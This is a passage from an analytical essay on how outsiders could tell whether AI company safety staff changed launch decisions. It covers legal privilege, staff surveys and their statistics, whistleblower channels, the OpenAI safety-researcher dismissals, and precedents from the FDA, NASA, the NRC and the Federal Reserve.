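In the United States, legal privilege generally protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. Showing these communications to an outside auditor can forfeit the protection, and opponents in a later lawsuit might then obtain them. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to withhold legal memos. But legal advice is one of the main rival explanations for a delay, and an auditor who can't see the memos may be unable to test that explanation. In the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, for example, the central question was what the legal department had said.

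Privilege covers the communication, not the underlying facts. A test result does not become privileged because someone copied a lawyer into the email. The company can also list the documents it is withholding, with dates, authors and recipients, as parties to lawsuits routinely do. In the invented launch, if the list showed no legal memo from before 3 March, legal advice would be a less likely explanation for the filter. A memo dated 27 February would leave the question open, and the auditor should report that.

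A company might abuse legal privilege by sending every safety recommendation through its lawyers. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A real claim of privilege is probably adequate justification, so the auditor would do better to report how much of the record was withheld. If lawyers were copied into 5% of safety recommendations before the audit and 80% afterwards, readers might suspect that the company was abusing privilege.

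Executives can also avoid leaving a record by talking in person or using disappearing messages, and they have more reason to do so if they expect an auditor or a court to read the records. WilmerHale advises AI companies to review how long they keep documents and to prepare for inquiries from the new Congress. That is ordinary legal advice, but an auditor should ask for the retention rules and check whether the company changed them shortly before a disputed launch.

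Decisions made in unrecorded conversations still leave some evidence, because somebody has to tell the engineers to add the filter and move the date. The auditor can see that the plan changed between two drafts and ask each person present why. If their answers agree and fit the code history, the finding may be fairly strong even without minutes. If nobody wrote down a reason and the answers conflict, the auditor should report that the change is unexplained.

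Companies could reduce gaps in their decision records by requiring a short written entry before anyone changes a launch plan, stating the reason for the change and the role of the person who requested it. Staff might write more guarded entries if they knew outsiders would read them, a problem other fields have faced for longer. But a two-sentence entry written the same day would be better evidence than an interview a year later.

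## Anonymous staff surveys and reporting channels

A concern appears in the decision record only if someone chose to write it down. An employee who mentioned a worry over lunch, or kept quiet because raising earlier worries had changed nothing, leaves no record for an auditor to find. A survey can reach these people because everyone who worked on a launch gets the same questions.

A survey also shows how common an objection is, whereas a complaint shows only that one person objected. If 40 people tested a model, it matters a great deal whether 1 or 25 of them say that executives overruled a safety concern. A survey that also asked about launches that went ahead on time would show how often the safety team objects.

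The survey result is the share of staff who report that executives overruled a concern, which readers can easily mistake for the share of concerns that were overruled. Twelve people who report this may all be describing the same meeting.

### Five questions about one launch

In the hypothetical launch discussed earlier, a company planned to release a model on 1 March but released it on 15 March, with a cybersecurity filter its safety team had requested. A survey about that launch could include five questions.

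| Question | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Before 1 March, did you see a test result or hear a specific reason to think this model was dangerous? | Whether a finding existed |
| Did you ask for a change to the launch because of it, or see someone else ask? What was the change? | Whether staff turned the finding into a recommendation |
| Did the executives accept the request, accept part of it, reject it or not answer? What reason did they give? | Whether the decision-makers relied on it |
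| Was the change in any launch plan before the safety team asked for it? | Whether the launch changed as a result |
| On 1 March, which of these was unfinished: the filter, other product work, computing capacity, legal review? | Whether a rival explanation fits |

Every question needs an "I don't know" option and a follow-up about how the respondent knows the answer. Product, computing and legal staff should get the same questions as the safety team. The survey omits the question of whether the launch would have gone differently without the safety team, because few employees could answer it and many would guess.

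### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic already uses staff surveys as safety evidence, though they cover its models and not its decisions. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes an "internal model use survey" among the autonomy tests. The surveys help Anthropic judge whether a model has reached the company's threshold for automated AI research.

Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6. One question was whether the model had at least a 50% chance of becoming a "drop-in L4", a substitute for an entry-level researcher, within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, one respondent never directly answered that question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

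In a survey of 16 people, each answer accounts for about 6 percentage points. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random from a large staff and all of them had clearly said no, as many as 17% of the whole staff might still have said yes if asked, at a 95% confidence level.

In its May review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse response options, and asked Anthropic to improve all three. METR agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

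METR also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In a 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when allowed to use AI tools, yet afterwards believed the tools had saved them 20% of their time. The tools have improved enormously since, but people who misjudge how a tool affects their own work are still unlikely to be good judges of what executives would have done without the safety team.

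*Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that one of the 18 people Anthropic surveyed about Claude Mythos Preview thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. If those 18 were a random sample, the result would be consistent with anywhere from almost none to 27% of staff holding that view. But averaging may be the wrong approach when some people know much more than others. If the person who said yes had spent a month giving the model a junior researcher's work, that answer might deserve more weight than the other 17. The same is true of a launch survey in which only one respondent attended the meeting where executives decided whether to launch.

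The Mythos card also cited a fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that it is unclear what Anthropic means by productivity and how far it endorses the figure. The figure could mean that Anthropic gains as much from its models as it would if each technical employee did four hours' work in every hour, but staff may have meant something much weaker. A survey that asked whether safety staff had "influence" over a launch would be equally ambiguous, since one respondent might count a politely received memo and another only a cancelled release.

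### When half the staff don't reply

Suppose a company sends a launch survey to 120 employees. Sixty reply, and 12 of them say that executives overruled a safety concern. That is 20% of respondents, but applying the figure to all 120 employees assumes that those who didn't reply had the same experiences as those who did.

Without that assumption, the survey gives only a range. If none of the 60 silent employees saw executives overrule a concern, the true share is 12 out of 120, or 10%. If all of them did, it is 72 out of 120, or 60%. The range is 50 percentage points wide because half the staff did not reply. If 108 people had replied and 22 had said yes, the range would be 18% to 28%.

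Surveying a larger company would not narrow the range. With 12,000 employees and the same response rate, it would still be 10% to 60%, although random error would be tiny.

An investigator can narrow the range with an openly stated assumption. If employees who didn't reply were between half and twice as likely as those who did to have seen executives overrule a concern, the share is between 15% and 30%. A better method is to choose some of the employees who didn't reply at random and try much harder to get their answers. To do this, whoever runs the survey needs a list of who has replied, kept separately from the replies.

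Non-response could bias the results in either direction, because employees who lost an argument may be keen to report it or may be the most afraid to. A survey sent only to current staff would miss people who left after losing an argument, so it should also go to anyone who worked on the launch and has since resigned.

### Letting a coin hide the answer

Randomised response is a survey method that protects people even from whoever reads their answers. The economist Stanley Warner proposed the first version in 1965. In a later version, each respondent privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth is.

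On average, half the respondents answer truthfully, a quarter say yes because of the coin, and a quarter say no because of the coin. If the true share is p, the expected share of yes answers is:

0.25 + 0.5 × p

Suppose 40 out of 100 people say yes to "Did executives overrule a safety concern of yours before this launch?" Subtracting 0.25 from 0.40 and dividing by 0.5 gives an estimate that executives overruled 30% of them. Nobody can tell which of the 40 were answering truthfully.

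The coin makes the estimate much less precise. The 95% margin of error is about 19 points, so the true share could be from 11% to 49%. If 30 out of 100 people had said yes to a direct question, the margin would be about 9 points. A randomised survey would need more than 450 respondents to match that precision.

The protection is also only partial. In this example, someone whose concern was overruled has a 75% chance of answering yes, and everyone else has a 25% chance, so a yes is three times as likely from someone who was overruled. A manager who learned that a particular employee had answered yes would raise the probability that executives had overruled that employee from 30% to 56%. The employee could still plausibly deny it, but someone worried about losing their job may want more protection.

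The method also depends on people following the coin, and some will refuse to say yes when the coin requires it because doing so feels like making an accusation. If one in five refuses, the yes answers fall from 40 to about 35, and the estimate drops from 30% to 20%. So the method is worth using when staff are frightened enough to lie in a direct survey and there are several hundred of them, but few safety teams are that large.

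### Small teams are hard to hide

Suppose eight people assessed a model for biological risks, and one of them thought the safeguards were too weak. Reporting in the survey results that "one member of the biological risk team objected" would practically identify that person to the other seven. Job title and years of service, or writing style in a free-text answer, can identify someone even in a much larger group.

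A common precaution is to publish no separate results for groups below a minimum size, such as ten people, but then the answers most relevant to attribution appear only as part of the company average. If executives overruled all eight members of a team in a company of 3,000, and no one else, the company-wide figure would be under 0.3%. Readers may also be able to work out a small group's results by subtraction. If a company reports that executives overruled a concern raised by 15 of its 120 employees, including 9 of the 112 outside an eight-person team, readers can work out that the other 6 were on the team. Even when a group is above the threshold, publishing its results reveals each member's answer if they all answered the same way.

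Randomised response would not help in a team of eight, because the noise from the coin flips would obscure the real answers. The company could combine several launches in one survey, which would make each respondent harder to identify, but the results would no longer show which launch changed. It would be more practical for an outside auditor to hold the answers and use them as leads, looking for a document that confirms an objection and citing only the document. For a very small team, private interviews like those METR requested at Anthropic are probably better than a survey, which would offer little real anonymity.

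### What surveys have found in hospitals and airlines

Aviation and health care have used staff surveys to study safety for decades. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, has a survey in which staff rate about 55 statements on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, respondents give their main role anonymously, and the survey has separate general and operational sections with space for comments. Topics include management's commitment to safety and how the organization handles risk.

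Staff surveys can detect differences in attitudes to hierarchy. *Error, stress, and teamwork in medicine and aviation* (Sexton, Thomas and Helmreich, 2000) compared answers from 1,033 staff in operating theatres and intensive care units with answers from more than 30,000 airline cockpit crew. It found that 97% of pilots rejected steep hierarchies, in which senior team members are not open to input from junior ones, compared with 55% of consultant surgeons.

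The survey also found that staff at different levels rated teamwork with consultant surgeons very differently, which a survey of surgeons alone would have missed. Among consultant surgeons, 64% reported a high level of teamwork with other consultant surgeons, compared with 28% of surgical nurses and 10% of trainee anaesthetists who reported a high level of teamwork with them.

An AI company could find a similar gap between executives who believe they listen to safety staff and staff who disagree. But Sexton and his colleagues measured attitudes, not whether a nurse's warning changed an operation, and a gap in perceptions does not show whose perception is right. A survey like theirs can change an outsider's starting estimate of how likely safety advice is to matter at a company, but judging a particular launch requires other evidence.

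The EU code of practice takes the same general approach. Measure 8.3 in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists seven example indicators of a healthy risk culture. One is that "anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks". The surveys should also find that staff know the channels for raising concerns and understand the company's safety framework. A company could get a perfect score on all three even if its executives had rejected every concern that staff raised. A more useful indicator on the list is that staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company acts on reports appropriately.

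The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works on protections for AI company employees, also has an independent survey under way. It developed the anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core part takes five minutes, and respondents can skip any question, including the one about where they work. AIWI lists the survey's subjects as awareness of concerns, barriers to speaking up, how concerns are evaluated, and channels for disclosure. The list does not include launch decisions, and there appears to be no published independent survey of AI company staff that covers them.

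AIWI does not intend to compare or rank companies. It has to check whether respondents are AI company staff, partly by asking trivial questions that only insiders could answer. A company has a staff list and could calculate its response rate exactly, but employees may not trust it with their answers. An outside auditor with access to the list would largely avoid both problems.

### Reporting channels

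A reporting channel lets an employee raise a problem without waiting for a survey. Anthropic has one for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. On 24 March 2026, the company published an updated policy on noncompliance reporting and retaliation that had been in force internally since February. The update added reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

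California's SB 53 requires something similar by law. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarizes the law's whistleblower provisions. AIWI has analyzed an earlier version of Anthropic's policy.

| | Anthropic's noncompliance policy | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
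| What they can report | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |
| Anonymous route | A reporting tool from an outside supplier, NAVEX | An internal process that every large developer must provide |
| Protection | The company's own ban on retaliation | A legal ban on retaliation, which the employee can ask a court to enforce |

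SB 53 also requires a large developer to send monthly updates to the person who made a report, covering its investigation and any action it has taken. At least quarterly, the developer must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report. If an employee reported on 20 February that a model was too dangerous to launch, these updates could establish when the company knew and what it said it would do.

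Both channels are for reporting serious danger or broken rules, but an executive can overrule safety staff without causing either. In the invented launch, the employee who thought the filter too weak might have had no breach to report if the company's framework let executives choose the filter. Anthropic's informal inquiries could be more revealing, because an employee can ask "Are we allowed to skip this test?" before anyone has broken a rule. If the company records the date of the question, that record would help show that the concern came before the decision.

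A lack of reports is only weak evidence that executives have not wrongly overridden a serious concern. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone reports such an override through the channel 10% of the time when it has happened and 1% of the time when it has not. A report then has a likelihood ratio of 10, while the absence of one has a ratio of 0.91 (0.90/0.99). An outsider who had put the probability of an override at 50% would lower it only to 48% if no report came.

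There are signs that few insiders use these channels. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports that many current and former insiders interviewed do not know, understand or trust their company's system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. In December 2025, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized OpenAI for running its channels through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI has since updated its policy, and The Information judged the new version better than Anthropic's. The same article reports that both companies and others in the industry have opposed laws that would protect whistleblowers, arguing that trade secrets might get out.

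Cases that become public can make reporting look more effective than it is. AIWI studied six named whistleblowers and found that each case led to some change at the company. Shane Jones, for example, raised concerns about violent and sexual images from Microsoft's Copilot Designer. Microsoft later updated some safety features but kept the product on the market. By then the company was also under outside pressure, so the update can't be credited to Jones alone. Six well-known cases are also weak evidence of how often reports succeed when nobody outside the company hears of them.

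### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that they allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

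OpenAI's public explanation was less specific, and the company has not disclosed what each person did. It said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later, after the three published their letter, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

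The researchers gave three different accounts:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's request. He wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports.
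- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable by people. According to the letter by Korbak and colleagues, board members and senior executives knew of this work, and Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.
- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In the letter's account, the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this to the executive within minutes.

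The reason Wang says she was given does not match "sharing confidential information". The letter also mentions rumours about a shared board-level memo, but the three say OpenAI never raised that allegation with them. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they believe the stated reasons were pretexts. OpenAI has repeatedly denied this.

OpenAI may have found real violations but punished them more harshly because of who committed them. To test this, an investigator would need to know how many other employees had shared similar material with outsiders or opened a message they shouldn't have, and what happened to them. OpenAI's account becomes much more believable if it dismissed all of them, while the researchers' account does if most received a warning. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish those files, such as the privacy of other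 staff, but an auditor could examine them.

The whistleblower rules discussed above might not have helped. SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate. The EU code's indicator on retaliation concerns information for the competent authorities. Neither mentions outside auditors such as METR, although auditors depend on employees speaking frankly to them. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organizations.

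The dismissals could also distort any later survey. Suppose 20% of staff have had a concern overruled by executives, and this share is the same before and after October. If 90% of those people were willing to say so before and only 50% are afterwards, the survey result falls from 18% to 10%. OpenAI could publish this as an improvement in its safety culture, even though only people's willingness to answer had changed. Staff might also reasonably wonder whether describing a launch to an outside survey counts as mishandling sensitive information. To get honest answers, a company would have to authorize them in writing beforehand and name the organization that will receive them.

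Fear has not stopped all employees from taking a position. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. That is a large number, but a petition includes only people who agree with it. Readers can't tell from the signatures how many of the other employees disagreed, how many agreed but were afraid to sign, and how many never saw it.

### Who knows, who is honest and who writes the questions

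Most employees don't know why executives made a decision, so the survey has to ask how each person knows what they report. Suppose 100 people answer a survey about a delayed launch, and 45 say that safety staff caused the delay. Only 10 of the 100 attended the meeting where executives moved the date, and 2 of those 10 say that safety staff were the cause. The other 43 learned it from the chief executive's message to all staff, so their answers count as one piece of evidence. The result to investigate is that 2 of the 10 people at the meeting said safety staff caused the delay.

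Even the 10 people at the meeting may know only what the executives said there, not their actual reasons. An executive who wanted more time because of a chip shortage might have found it more comfortable to credit the safety team for the delay. The survey therefore provides its strongest evidence on whether staff raised a concern and asked for a change, weaker evidence on whether the executives relied on that concern, and the weakest evidence on what would have happened without it.

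Bias from loyalty or grievance is harder to correct. Many employees own shares in their company, and some have built their careers on the belief that working there makes AI safer. Others have just lost an argument or a promotion. Questions about events leave less room for these biases than questions about approval. An auditor can check answers to "Did the launch plan include the filter on 19 February?" against the files, whereas answers to "Does leadership take safety seriously?" mostly reflect mood. It also helps to compare the answers of groups with different interests, such as the safety team and the product managers who wanted to launch on time.

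A company that writes its own survey can avoid awkward questions. It might ask whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns but not whether anyone acted on them. It could also run the survey just after a popular decision to delay a model, or run several surveys and publish only the most favorable one. To prevent this, the company could let an outside auditor write the questions and publish them, with the survey dates, before anyone replies. The auditor would then publish how many people were invited and the full count of answers to every question, including "I don't know" and no answer, combining groups where a count would identify someone. METR found Anthropic's miscounted answer because Anthropic had given it non-public material to check, and someone reading only the risk report could not have noticed the error.

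## How other fields record who objected, and what disclosure does to candour

A signed and dated objection shows who objected, to what and when, whereas a survey can only estimate how many people objected to a launch. Some US government agencies collect such objections routinely, and a few have published them within days of the decision.

### The approval of eteplirsen

In June 2015, Sarepta Therapeutics asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell eteplirsen, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in the United States. Boys with this genetic disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells, and most die before they are 40. Sarepta designed the drug to help about 13% of patients make a shortened form of the protein.

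The FDA can grant accelerated approval before a company has shown that a drug helps patients, if the drug changes a laboratory measure in a way that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Everyone involved accepted dystrophin as the measure, but they disagreed about how much of it patients would need. In the most reliable study, the average increase in 12 patients was between 0.22% and 0.32% of the normal level. Ellis Unger, who ran the office that would ordinarily have made the decision, thought patients would need about 10%.

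The review team unanimously recommended refusing the application. Janet Woodcock, director of the FDA's drug centre, overruled them, and Unger appealed. Borio (2016), in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, reconstructed most of what happened that year:

- **25 April:** A committee of outside advisers voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval.
- **4 May:** Woodcock told the reviewers that she intended to approve the drug. They had not yet finished even their draft reviews.
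- **31 May:** She discussed a draft of her decision with them. According to Unger, he and senior colleagues urged her to wait for data from another study.
- **3 June:** The FDA asked Sarepta for those data and said it expected to approve the drug within four business days if they showed a meaningful increase.
- **27 June:** The data arrived and were disappointing, so the four days passed without an approval.
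- **14 July:** Woodcock signed her decision to approve. Unger finished his own memo two days later and appealed on 18 July.
- **8 August:** Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, sent the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, her report on the appeal.
- **16 September:** Califf upheld Woodcock's decision, and the FDA approved eteplirsen three days later.

Borio chaired a board whose job was to review the process. It interviewed Woodcock, Unger, the centre's ombudsman and a reviewer who asked to remain anonymous. The board found that Unger had had an adequate chance to make his case, but urged Califf to review the science or appoint experts to do so. Borio added her own opinion that the data did not support approval. Califf replied that he would overrule a centre director only if the data could not support the decision, as BioPharma Dive reported.

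The FDA published the main documents in the week of the approval. Some weeks later it released 300 pages of internal emails, according to CQ Roll Call's *After Controversial Drug Decision, FDA Tries Transparency*.

| Link | Public evidence | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A finding existed | Reviews and laboratory results | Certain; both sides accepted that the increase was tiny |
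| Staff made a recommendation | The reviewers' unanimous advice to refuse | Certain |
| The decision-maker relied on it | Woodcock's memo, the board's interviews, Califf's ruling | Woodcock knew the arguments and rejected them; her full reasons remain in dispute |
| The outcome changed | Dated drafts, letters and the appeal | Staff did not stop the approval but probably delayed it |

The delay is the most interesting result for attribution, because an outsider can attribute about two months of it to a named person who lost the argument. Woodcock had a draft decision by the end of May, and her colleagues' request to wait is a good explanation for why she didn't sign it then. The approval came 67 days after she did sign. Unger's appeal probably accounts for most of that time, since the approval came three days after Califf's ruling.

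Woodcock's reasons are harder to establish. She told the board that she had used her medical and scientific judgement, but also that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized" and would otherwise lack the money to keep studying such drugs. The comment about money troubled Califf, who questioned her and concluded that she had decided on the science alone. Unger feared that approval would suggest political pressure had guided the FDA. Although all of these officials put their views in writing or gave an interview, outsiders still can't be sure how much the company's finances mattered.

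The memos' dates revealed a smaller problem. Woodcock wrote in her memo of 14 July that she had read Unger's decisional memo, but he did not finish it until 16 July, so she had apparently seen a draft. While completing the final version, Unger noticed that two analyses of the same patients' original muscle samples differed roughly tenfold. He told the board that knowing this would probably not have changed her mind. His concession is strong evidence because it weakened his own complaint about the process.

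The emails also suggest that Borio influenced the wording of the ruling. She objected that Califf's draft never mentioned the 0.3% increase, and Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports that the final version identified the amount of dystrophin as a key point of disagreement. The FDA declined to release the draft, so the two versions can't be compared directly.

### Reviewers who stopped arguing

When Woodcock circulated the draft of her final memo in July, only three people sent comments, and two of them mostly corrected or added facts. The anonymous reviewer knew the relevant research well and could have contributed, but believed that Woodcock had already decided. Without this reviewer's account to the board, someone reading the comments might think that the reviewers had come to agree with her.

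The board feared that her early involvement "could have chilled scientific debate". The reviewers went quiet because a superior had announced a preference, which could happen just as easily in a company that publishes nothing. An AI company could reduce this risk by having safety staff sign their recommendations before any executive states a preference. After the dispute, at least two members of the review team had left the FDA or were leaving. Lincoln Daily News reported that the lead reviewer, Ronald Farkas, had quit.

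Disputes on this scale are rare. The FDA must publish its reviews within 30 days of approving a new kind of drug, so researchers can count recorded objections. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examined all 174 sets of documents for new drugs approved from 2011 to 2015. It found some disagreement in 42 sets (24%), but disagreement about whether to approve the drug in only 12 (7%).

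Outsiders lack this kind of base rate for AI safety teams. But the 7% covers only approved drugs, so it omits every case in which reviewers persuaded the FDA to reject a drug, much as system cards omit cancelled models.

Of the 12 drugs approved despite such a disagreement, 11 came with a requirement for further studies or a programme to manage risks. An investigator would need to know how many of the other 162 drugs came with similar conditions before crediting the objectors.

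### A safety chief votes against a shuttle launch

NASA is a closer match for an AI company in one respect, because it built and operated the space shuttle whose safety it was judging. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia. Discovery's tank shed another large piece in July 2005. NASA removed the part of the tank that the foam had come from, but by June 2006 it had not redesigned the smaller foam ramps that protected brackets on the tank from ice.

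At the flight readiness review for Discovery's next mission, STS-121, the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, voted "no-go" because they wanted NASA to redesign the ramps first. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to fly on 1 July anyway.

Both men added handwritten notes to the Certificate of Flight Readiness, the document on which senior officials sign off a launch. They wrote that they did not oppose Griffin's decision because the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait for rescue on the space station (Harwood, 2006, *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew*). The notes show that the disagreement was mainly about the risk of losing the shuttle. Someone who saw only the votes would think the administrator had ignored a warning about the astronauts' lives.

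Griffin gave his reasons publicly. *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision* (Harwood, 2006) reports that he disputed the engineers' rating of the hazard as "probable/catastrophic". Spaceflight Now reported that he also accepted some risk to the programme to meet a 2010 deadline for finishing the space station. An AI executive who overruled a safety team would probably be much less willing to cite the schedule.

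NASA disclosed all this quickly. The transcript of NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006) shows Griffin and other managers answering questions on the afternoon of the decision. Two days later, O'Connor and Scolese explained their reservations in a joint NASA statement (2006), and the agency released documents from the review the same week.

The documents show unusually clearly that two senior officials asked for a delay and did not get one. Discovery did launch three days late, on 4 July, but because of bad weather. Its safe return does not show that Griffin was right about the foam, since a single flight can return safely despite a serious hazard.

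A vote can change who takes responsibility for a launch even when the launch goes ahead, and O'Connor's may have done so. He said he voted "no-go" partly to make sure the decision went up to Griffin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*.

### Formal objections at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, has separate procedures for objecting before and after it adopts a position. Under its non-concurrence process (NRC, 2020), an employee can formally decline to agree with a draft that staff are still reviewing. A differing professional opinion challenges a position the agency has already adopted. According to the NRC's summary, employees and contractors may file one on technical, legal or policy questions.

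A panel examines the opinion and reports to a senior manager, who decides the case. The employee can appeal. The 2023 version of the directive (NRC, 2023) lets deputy office directors and deputy regional administrators make the decision and adds a faster route for cases that don't need the full process. The NRC can publish the documents after it closes a case, with sensitive material removed, but it has discretion over what it releases.

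The choice of panel can affect the result. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Decision Making* describes a case brought by Pruett, an NRC employee of nearly 25 years. The agency had allowed the Palo Verde nuclear plant to run one reactor for up to 21 days, and later up to 62, with an emergency diesel generator out of service. Pruett argued that this departed from NRC regulations.

One panel member came from Pruett's list of candidates, and management selected the other three. The panel reported that it "was not unanimous" in concluding that staff should have approved the changes. Outsiders can therefore tell that at least one member sided with Pruett to some extent, which a verdict alone would have hidden. But the NRC had already granted the permissions, so his objection came too late to change the original decision.

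The non-concurrence process is the better model for attributing an AI launch, because an investigator can compare the documents from before and after an objection to a draft. A differing professional opinion would be more useful for changing the rules that apply to later launches.

Staff do not necessarily trust such procedures. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), former commissioners, managers and staff met in June 2025 to discuss the NRC's working culture, and one of the four sessions covered improvements to both procedures.

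### What publication did to the Federal Reserve's debates

People may speak less freely if they expect outsiders to read their words. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the part of the US central bank that sets interest rates. Its staff taped meetings to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In the autumn of 1993, members learned that staff had kept transcripts. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish these and all future transcripts with a delay of about five years.

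Alan Greenspan, then the chairman, had warned Congress that members would stop testing half-formed ideas if the public would soon read them. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2014) quote the warning in an early draft of their research on the change. Transcripts exist from before and after 1993, so researchers have been able to check whether he was right.

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) models committee members who care about their careers and tests the model on what members said in meetings. Votes alone can miss dissent, because a member can argue against a proposal and then vote for it. After 1993, members became less willing to voice disagreement about the interest rate and about the committee's "bias", its signal of which way rates might move next.

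A comparison of two periods cannot fully exclude other causes. The committee gained new members, and economic conditions may have given it less to argue about. With only one committee and one change of policy to study, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for two opposing effects. Members who expect an audience may prepare better, which the paper calls discipline, or avoid standing out, which it calls conformity. The study covers 149 meetings under Greenspan, from 1987 to 2006. It measures what each member talked about with a statistical method that groups words into 40 topics based on which words tend to appear together.

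Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with experienced ones to separate the effect of publication from other changes, on the theory that newer members have more reputation to build. As an invented example, suppose newcomers went from ten remarks per meeting to six after 1993, while veterans went from ten to eight. Something that affected everyone could explain two of the newcomers' four lost remarks, so they would attribute only the other two to publication. But if publication also made veterans speak less, this method misses that part of its effect.

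Hansen and colleagues found large changes in how members communicated, and evidence of both effects. When discussing the economy, newer members covered more topics and used more figures. When debating where to set interest rates, they spoke up less and stayed closer to the topics Greenspan raised. The researchers then measured a member's influence by whether others later took up the topics that member had introduced. Newer members gained influence by this measure, which suggests that better preparation outweighed conformity.

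That measure captures influence over the conversation. A member could steer the discussion without changing the interest rate, so the result does not show that publication improved decisions. Writing for general readers, the researchers described the debates as "better informed, though sterile".

Committee members can also have the real argument in private before the meeting. The transcript would then show less disagreement even if members disagreed as much as ever. An AI company that published the minutes of its launch meetings should expect some arguments to move out of those meetings in the same way.

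### How guardedness affects attribution

The main problem guardedness creates for attribution is that an outsider can infer less from a file with no objection in it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety employee who objects to a launch will record the objection 80% of the time if the file stays private, but only 50% of the time if the company will publish it. Suppose also that an employee with no objection never records one, and that an outsider starts with a 50% probability that the employee objected. If the outsider could read a private file and found no objection, that probability would fall to 17%. With a published file, it would fall only to 33%.

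The published file may still be more useful, since most outsiders would never see the private one. An objection that an employee is willing to publish is also at least as good evidence as a private one, because it took more courage to write.

Publishing objections could also encourage too many of them. An employee who expects blame if a model causes harm has a reason to record a doubt about every launch. If half the staff did this, outsiders would learn little from any single objection. A company could discourage this by asking each objector to request a specific change and say what evidence would resolve the objection.

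### Names, timing and detail

The Federal Reserve evidence concerns verbatim transcripts of live debate, which are probably the hardest kind of record to combine with candour. Most of the evidence in the eteplirsen case came instead from signed reviews and memos, whose writers had time to choose their words and knew that others would read them. A short written recommendation and a written reply would give investigators most of what they need and still let executives think aloud in meetings.

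Roles are usually enough for the public version, though in a small team they identify the person. The internal file should include names so that an auditor knows whom to interview.

Some information can come out at once and the rest later. On the day of a decision, the Federal Reserve now announces how each member voted. It publishes minutes without names three weeks later and transcripts after about five years. An AI company could similarly disclose on launch day that staff had objected and how executives responded, then publish the fuller discussion later.

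A five-year delay would be too long for most purposes. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, so the record of its disputed safety review would come out in November 2028, two and a half years after Murati testified about it. Models age quickly, and test results that would help a competitor today may have little value in two years. A delay of about two years might therefore protect most secrets, but staff who expected to work in the same small industry for decades would still have reason to worry.

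Giving the record only to a regulator would embarrass people less, but, as with the EU's confidential Model Reports, former employees could not correct it.

### What an AI company could copy

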